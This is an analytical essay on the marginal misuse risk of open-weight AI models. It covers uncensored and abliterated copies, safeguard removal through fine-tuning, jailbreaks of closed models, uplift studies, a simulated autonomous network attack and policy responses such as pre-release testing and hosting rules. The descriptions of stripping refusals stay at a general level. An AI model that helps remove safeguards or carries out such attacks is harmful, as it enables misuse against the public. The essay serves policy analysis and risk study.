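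Most of the 229 GitHub applications that Lin and colleagues examined had harmless purposes, such as processing documents, running a voice assistant or giving medical information. Their developers may have picked an uncensored model because the standard one refused reasonable questions, or because it was popular. The developer of the removal program gives a political reason: he objects to a few large companies deciding what people may ask an AI. Outsiders cannot see how private copies are used, so nobody knows what share of the people who run altered models mean harm.

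## How much risk a release of weights adds

Nobody knows how often people misuse altered models, so counting known cases can't show how much harm a release does. The usual alternative is to ask what people can do with a new model that they couldn't do without it.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. In their six-step method, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the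 studies incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they did not by themselves show that open models had increased it.

The researchers also applied the method to two other threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, needed little skill to use, ran on a phone, and had already caused documented harm. Neither kind of model could be recalled after release, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine how much risk a release adds.

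The result for software flaws dates from February 2024 and is due for review. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with open models, but an open-weight model has since completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself.

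The *Background* chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, uses a stricter definition. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from each of three things: comparable closed models, weights that are already public, and other technology, including search engines and AI models too small to count as dangerous (for example, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters).

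Let p_new be an attacker's chance of success with the new model, and let p_closed, p_other and p_open be the chances with the best closed model, the best other technology and the best open-weight model already available. The three conditions together amount to

$$\Delta p = p_{\text{new}} - \max(p_{\text{closed}},\, p_{\text{other}},\, p_{\text{open}})$$

so the attacker's best existing alternative sets the baseline. This keeps regulators from blaming a new model for what people could do anyway. But NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

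### The argument for concern

The argument that open-weight releases are dangerous has five premises: users can remove the safeguards, the altered model is of real help in causing harm, people who would misuse it can obtain and run it, other tools do not serve them as well, and nobody can undo the release.

The evidence that users can remove the safeguards is very strong. Defenders of open models mostly reply that closed models have the same weakness. People jailbreak closed models, and Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed releases are safer. However, a closed provider can fix a weakness it discovers for every user and ban the people exploiting it. It is hard to say how much protection this adds. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter says that experts understand little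 about how well different safeguards work, but that those available only to closed models might add a lot.

Evidence for real uplift is weaker. In the largest laboratory trial with novices, people with access to the models did not complete the central tasks significantly more often than people with only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, and note that information may not be the main obstacle. These results weaken the case for concern about novices in biology, but not the case for concern about hacking, where a model can carry out some of the attack itself and attackers don't need laboratory skills. The studies are also older than the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Real uplift is therefore plausible for hacking but unproven for biology, and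 it may differ between models.

Sceptics also doubt that people who intend harm would use such models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Hardware also limits misuse, because most people can't run the largest models at home.

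However, small altered models run on ordinary computers, and a company already sells access to a large one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide potential users into four groups, from ordinary users who never work with the weights directly to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. They point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for others to use. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Z.ai therefore has an interest in the future of open releases, which makes its admission that ordinary users can benefit from other people's tampering more credible.

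The fourth premise, that other tools do not serve these people as well, is the hardest to assess. A would-be attacker can search the web, lie to a closed chatbot or download last year's open-weight model. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises the related objection that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious people elsewhere. This is a strong argument against restrictions in one country but a weaker one about a particular release, because the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability has no equivalent that people can run privately. A closed model that gives the same answer is a worse tool for attackers, because using it might get them reported.

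Finally, nobody can undo a release. This matters somewhat less for hacking as a model ages, because newer models overtake it and defenders repair the software flaws it can find, though many organisations run old software for years. Age reduces the concern less in biology, where nobody can issue a patch for a pathogen. Irreversibility matters mainly because it makes errors about the other premises more serious. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can always publish the weights of a closed model later but can never make an open-weight model closed again. Waiting therefore keeps both options open, but it also delays the benefits of release. Kapoor and colleagues say that their own method does not account for this delay.

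### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented and only show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that N people attempt a certain kind of cyberattack each year, that each succeeds with probability p, and that each success causes harm H. The expected harm per year is

$$R = N\,p\,H$$

If the number of attackers per year, N, stays the same, a release that raises each attacker's chance of success by Δp adds N × Δp × H of harm per year, where H is the harm from one successful attack. Suppose N is 500 and H is $2 million. If attackers with only the internet succeed 1 percent of the time, 5 attacks succeed each year and cause $10 million of harm.

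Five developers then release open-weight models one after another, and each model raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points over the last. Each release adds

$$500 \times 0.004 \times \$2\text{ million} = \$4\text{ million}$$

a year, and each developer can honestly call this a small increase over what was already available. But after the fifth release the chance of success is 3 percent, 15 attacks succeed each year, and the harm has tripled to $30 million. In general, with p_0 for the chance before any release and p_k for the chance after release k,

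$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (p_k - p_{k-1}) = p_n - p_0$$

so the increases add up to the full change even if no single one looks alarming. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the same warning about successive releases. They recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release.

The risk added by releasing the fifth model's weights also depends on the baseline. In the table, the chance of success with a closed model is also invented, and the last row assumes that a rival would have released an equally capable model a month later.

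| Alternative to the fifth model | Chance of success with the alternative | Extra successes in the first year | Extra harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 1.0% | 10 | $20 million |
| A closed model with its safeguards | 2.2% | 4 | $8 million |
| The fourth open-weight model | 2.6% | 2 | $4 million |
| A rival's equal model, one month later | 2.6%, then 3.0% | about 0.2 | about $0.3 million |

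All four rows are correct answers to different questions. The internet alone is the right baseline for a government that wants to know how much open-weight models as a whole have changed the danger. The fourth open-weight model is the right baseline for judging what the fifth release adds to those before it, and applying NTIA's three conditions here would lead to the same choice. The last row is the most favourable to the developer, but if all five developers expect a rival to follow within a month, each can conclude that its own release does almost no harm, even though the total still triples.

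The number of attackers can change too. If the fifth model is so easy to use that it attracts another 100 people, the yearly harm would be 600 × 0.03 × $2 million, or $36 million. That is $10 million more than before the release, instead of $4 million more. A ready-made altered model might attract more attackers even if it is no more capable than the original.

For rare catastrophes, the estimate depends almost entirely on guesses. If five groups a year attempted an attack that would cause $1 trillion of harm, and a model raised each group's chance of success by one in ten thousand, the added expected harm would be $500 million a year. If the increase were one in a hundred thousand, it would be $50 million. No feasible trial could distinguish between these increases. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that quantifying marginal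 risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if one could perfectly predict how models would perform. The formula is most useful for identifying which assumption people disagree about.

### A small Llama and a frontier model

The developer of a new Llama or Mistral model with about 8 billion parameters can expect altered copies to appear soon after the release, but people can already download thousands of similar ones. The new model therefore probably adds almost no risk in hacking or biology, even if tampering removes its safeguards completely. This holds even if an altered copy scores near zero on a refusal test, as the abliterated Llama 3.1 8B does, because the copy still contains no more knowledge than comparable models.

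This reasoning depends on the task. Small models can already write useful scam messages or extremist propaganda, and a new model might add to that risk if it were much better in a language that earlier models handled badly. Image models also show that altered open weights can lead to serious harm at scale. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Those models were useful for the crime because people could adapt them, not because they scored well on science exams. No comparable harm from altered language models has been documented so clearly.

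A frontier open-weight model may be able to do something that no earlier downloadable model could. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got about 50% further than GLM-5.2. Its release added a moderate amount of hacking ability compared with GLM-5.2, and much more compared with the web alone. The comparison with closed models depends on how often attackers can get past those models' safeguards, which the testers had switched off.

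Mistral Large 4 probably falls between these two cases. It trails the Chinese models, so it should add little risk beyond theirs if its ability in dangerous fields matches its general ability. Only tests of an altered copy could confirm this. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, tests of the released version will become less informative as open-weight models get larger.

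The same framework bases the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit, models level with it standard tests, and models well below it lighter treatment. This saves effort on harmless releases. But if open-weight models always stay some months behind, this rule alone might always give them less scrutiny, however dangerous they become in absolute terms. The framework partly corrects for this with "red lines", fixed limits on dangerous capability in fields such as hacking and biology. When a model crosses one, its release stops until the developer has evaluated it again. If the lag remains stable, the framework would have to rely mainly on these limits to catch dangerous open-weight models.

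### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's answer

In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models led to a public dispute. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains a letter urging Washington not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 when Anthropic's chief executive replied on 27 July (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*), and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), although both sell mostly closed models.

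The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that closed models also carry risks, because outsiders may not notice when these models fail and dependence on a few providers creates single points of failure. They said open models let more people find weaknesses and build safeguards, and let businesses keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier. They asked the government to help start-ups get computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions. They also wanted protections to address "real and demonstrated harms".

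Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they improve access, competition and customers' control. He also argued that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He was more concerned that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful models, whether or not they published the weights. He proposed to address this with tighter controls on chip sales and action against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He wanted to address misuse with mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

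Neither side wanted a ban. One disagreement was about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's use of open-weight models against an intruder supports the signatories' view, at least for security work. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. That asymmetry is real, but the laboratory trial did not establish whether models provide that kind of help. Each side could be right about a different field, so a general claim that openness helps or harms defence is probably too broad to be useful.

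The other part is whether the evidence or the release must come first. If governments act only on demonstrated harm, the weights that caused it will already be on people's computers. NTIA warned in 2024 that evidence to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after their release. Tests before release can avoid this problem if they are good enough to detect the danger. Amodei has the better argument on this point, and his proposal does not presume that open models will fail the tests. The signatories also called for rigorous testing, though they did not say that a developer should have to pass a test before publishing weights.

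Compulsory testing works only where governments enforce it, and Amodei concedes that it would have to be global and include China. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Chinese developers have shown modest signs that they will accept some limits without a treaty. Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Neither step proves that Chinese developers would accept an outside body's decision to stop a release.

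Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that run these models, and the signatories include companies that host them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic was heading for a potential trillion-dollar stock market listing, and that its refusal to sign left it alone defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show which side is right.

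Before the dispute, US policy leaned toward openness. In 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights and instead to build the capacity to monitor and respond. According to a summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency wanted officials to track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and it left open the option of restricting access later. The British institute's estimate of the lag in hacking is the kind of measurement NTIA wanted, but governments still have to decide what lag, or what level of ability, should make them act.

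### Altered copies on public sites

A separate argument concerns websites that distribute altered models. CBS News reported in October that Tech Against Terrorism wanted to ban stripped models from public repositories. The group's own wording, quoted by The National, was milder. The organisation asked companies to keep altered copies that fail an independent test out of search results, recommendations and app stores, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants access. It said it was not asking for an end to open-weight releases.

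Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but rejected some of the recommendations. He told CBS News that they were incompatible with open research, went beyond what groups of academics and open-source developers usually propose, and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He didn't explain how in the quoted statement, but one plausible reason is that researchers use altered models to study how refusals work and how to make them last, as in several of the tampering experiments. Identity checks would hinder this work less than a ban would, but they would end anonymous access for everyone, including people who only want a model that answers reasonable questions.

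The proposed test also has a consistency problem. Every altered model failed Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, but so did dozens of unaltered ones. A rule limited to altered models could therefore hide one of them while still listing an unaltered model that also failed. Extending the rule to every model that failed would be fairer, but it would then cover most of the models the organisation ranked.

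Hosting rules might still reduce casual misuse. A few prolific uploaders account for most downloads of altered models, so a host could affect most of the supply by acting on those accounts. Someone more determined could use another site or remove the refusals themselves in minutes. In the formula, hosting rules mainly reduce N, the number of people who try, and have little effect on the chance of success for those who remain. They would help most against crimes that many people commit on impulse, and least against a planned attack by a capable group.

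Rules for the companies that run models for customers could be more effective, particularly for very large models. The Combating Terrorism Center article calls for extending obligations along the supply chain to these companies. A service selling access to an altered frontier model has servers, payments and customers, so a government can regulate it in ways it can't regulate a file on someone's laptop. The service could move to a more permissive country, but moving would at least put its owners to some trouble or expense.

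Also in October, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and others, examined how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and try to work out what caused it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how a cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI may occur.

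Both sides of the debate mostly argue from general principles, so predictions that events can prove wrong are a useful addition. But a pre-mortem assumes that an attack has happened, so it can show how one might come about but not how likely it is. Even a real attack would provide little evidence about marginal risk unless investigators could establish which model the attackers used, whether anyone had altered it, and what the attackers could have done without it.

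### Tests and delays before release

The most useful test a developer can run before publishing weights is to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider every kind of change a user could make, including fine-tuning, deleting weights, merging several models and shifting activations. They also recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and repeating the relevant tests whenever the training data, methods or tools change.

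Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to measure how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, according to The National. It also says developers should not release a model that fails a common test. The published results would show whether tamper resistance is improving, but at present most would probably be the same, since the safeguards of nearly every tested model are easy to remove. Testing what the altered model can do would reveal more about marginal risk, but it costs much more. The organisation's founder says its benchmark costs $500 to run, while OpenAI imagined an adversary with a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

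Governments have begun to arrange some testing. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring their hacking ability. But developers can decline the review, and outsiders cannot use classified results to judge a model they have downloaded. The article criticises the lack of any plan to test models on terrorist requests in general.

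Staged release gives testers more time. A developer first offers the model to selected partners or through its own service, where it can still withdraw access, and publishes the weights later. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders time, but Anthropic and the company Abliteration both still removed the safeguards once the weights were out. Delay is useful only if the developer will change its plans when a test goes badly or if defenders use the time to prepare.

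The time between a model's launch and the release of its weights may also be too short to assess the risk. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Moonshot allowed 11 days between launching Kimi K3 on its own service and its deadline for publishing the weights. In that time, the British and American institutes completed a preliminary test of the model's hacking ability, but not a study of what a skilled adversary could do with it.

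Developers also lack a common standard for deciding when to publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed rules and practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found large differences between developers. It proposes several levels of openness, based on a rigorous risk assessment. Tse and colleagues similarly suggest full release for models whose altered versions pose a broadly acceptable risk, restricted or staged release for a middle group, and suspension for models that cross a red line. Restrictions on the middle group hold only until the weights are public, so a developer that later publishes them has to show that the risk has fallen in the meantime.

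### Tracing altered models

Developers can try to mark a model so that others can recognise altered copies of it. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text a model writes, and a fingerprint is a signal in the model itself that links a copy to the original. Tse and colleagues say that both are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in closed services. A user who can change the weights may be able to remove either one along with the model's refusals.

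Tracing would not prevent private misuse, but it could help investigators afterwards. If police found a model on a seized computer, a fingerprint could identify the original model. It could also identify the model behind a website that gave it an invented name, as Muah.AI did with its altered Mistral and Llama models. Casper and colleagues treat these methods as a way to study how open-weight models spread and what people use them for, which would help fill the largest gap in the evidence on marginal risk.

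### The EU's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its duties, as Kapoor and colleagues noted. The exemption covers some documentation duties for general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence, but it does not extend to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For the largest Llama 2 model this gives

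$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23}$$

or about a twelfth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and over 15 trillion tokens, comes to more than three times the threshold. The rule therefore separates small models from large ones roughly as the analysis of marginal risk does, though computing power is a crude measure of what a model can do.

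Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the models secure. The first two duties suit open-weight models because a provider can carry them out before release. But the Article does not specifically require testing with fine-tuning attacks, and a provider that tested only with prompts could badly underestimate the risk from an altered model. Incidents are harder to track when the provider cannot see how people use its model, and protecting the weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them.

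The Act does little about people who alter models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, the rough criterion is that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who uses it to remove a model's refusals and publishes the copy would not normally take on a provider's duties. Other laws may still apply to what they or their users do with the copy.

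### Defences outside the model

These measures come too late for weights that are already public. The remaining option is to make attacks harder whichever model the attacker uses. Tse and colleagues give as examples stronger cybersecurity, mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, and public education about disinformation. In their view, the acceptable capability of an openly released model depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm.

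In the invented example, stopping the fifth release would prevent $4 million of harm a year. Better software maintenance that halved every attacker's chance of success would prevent $15 million, even with all five models in circulation. However, it would have to reach the organisations that are slowest to repair their systems.
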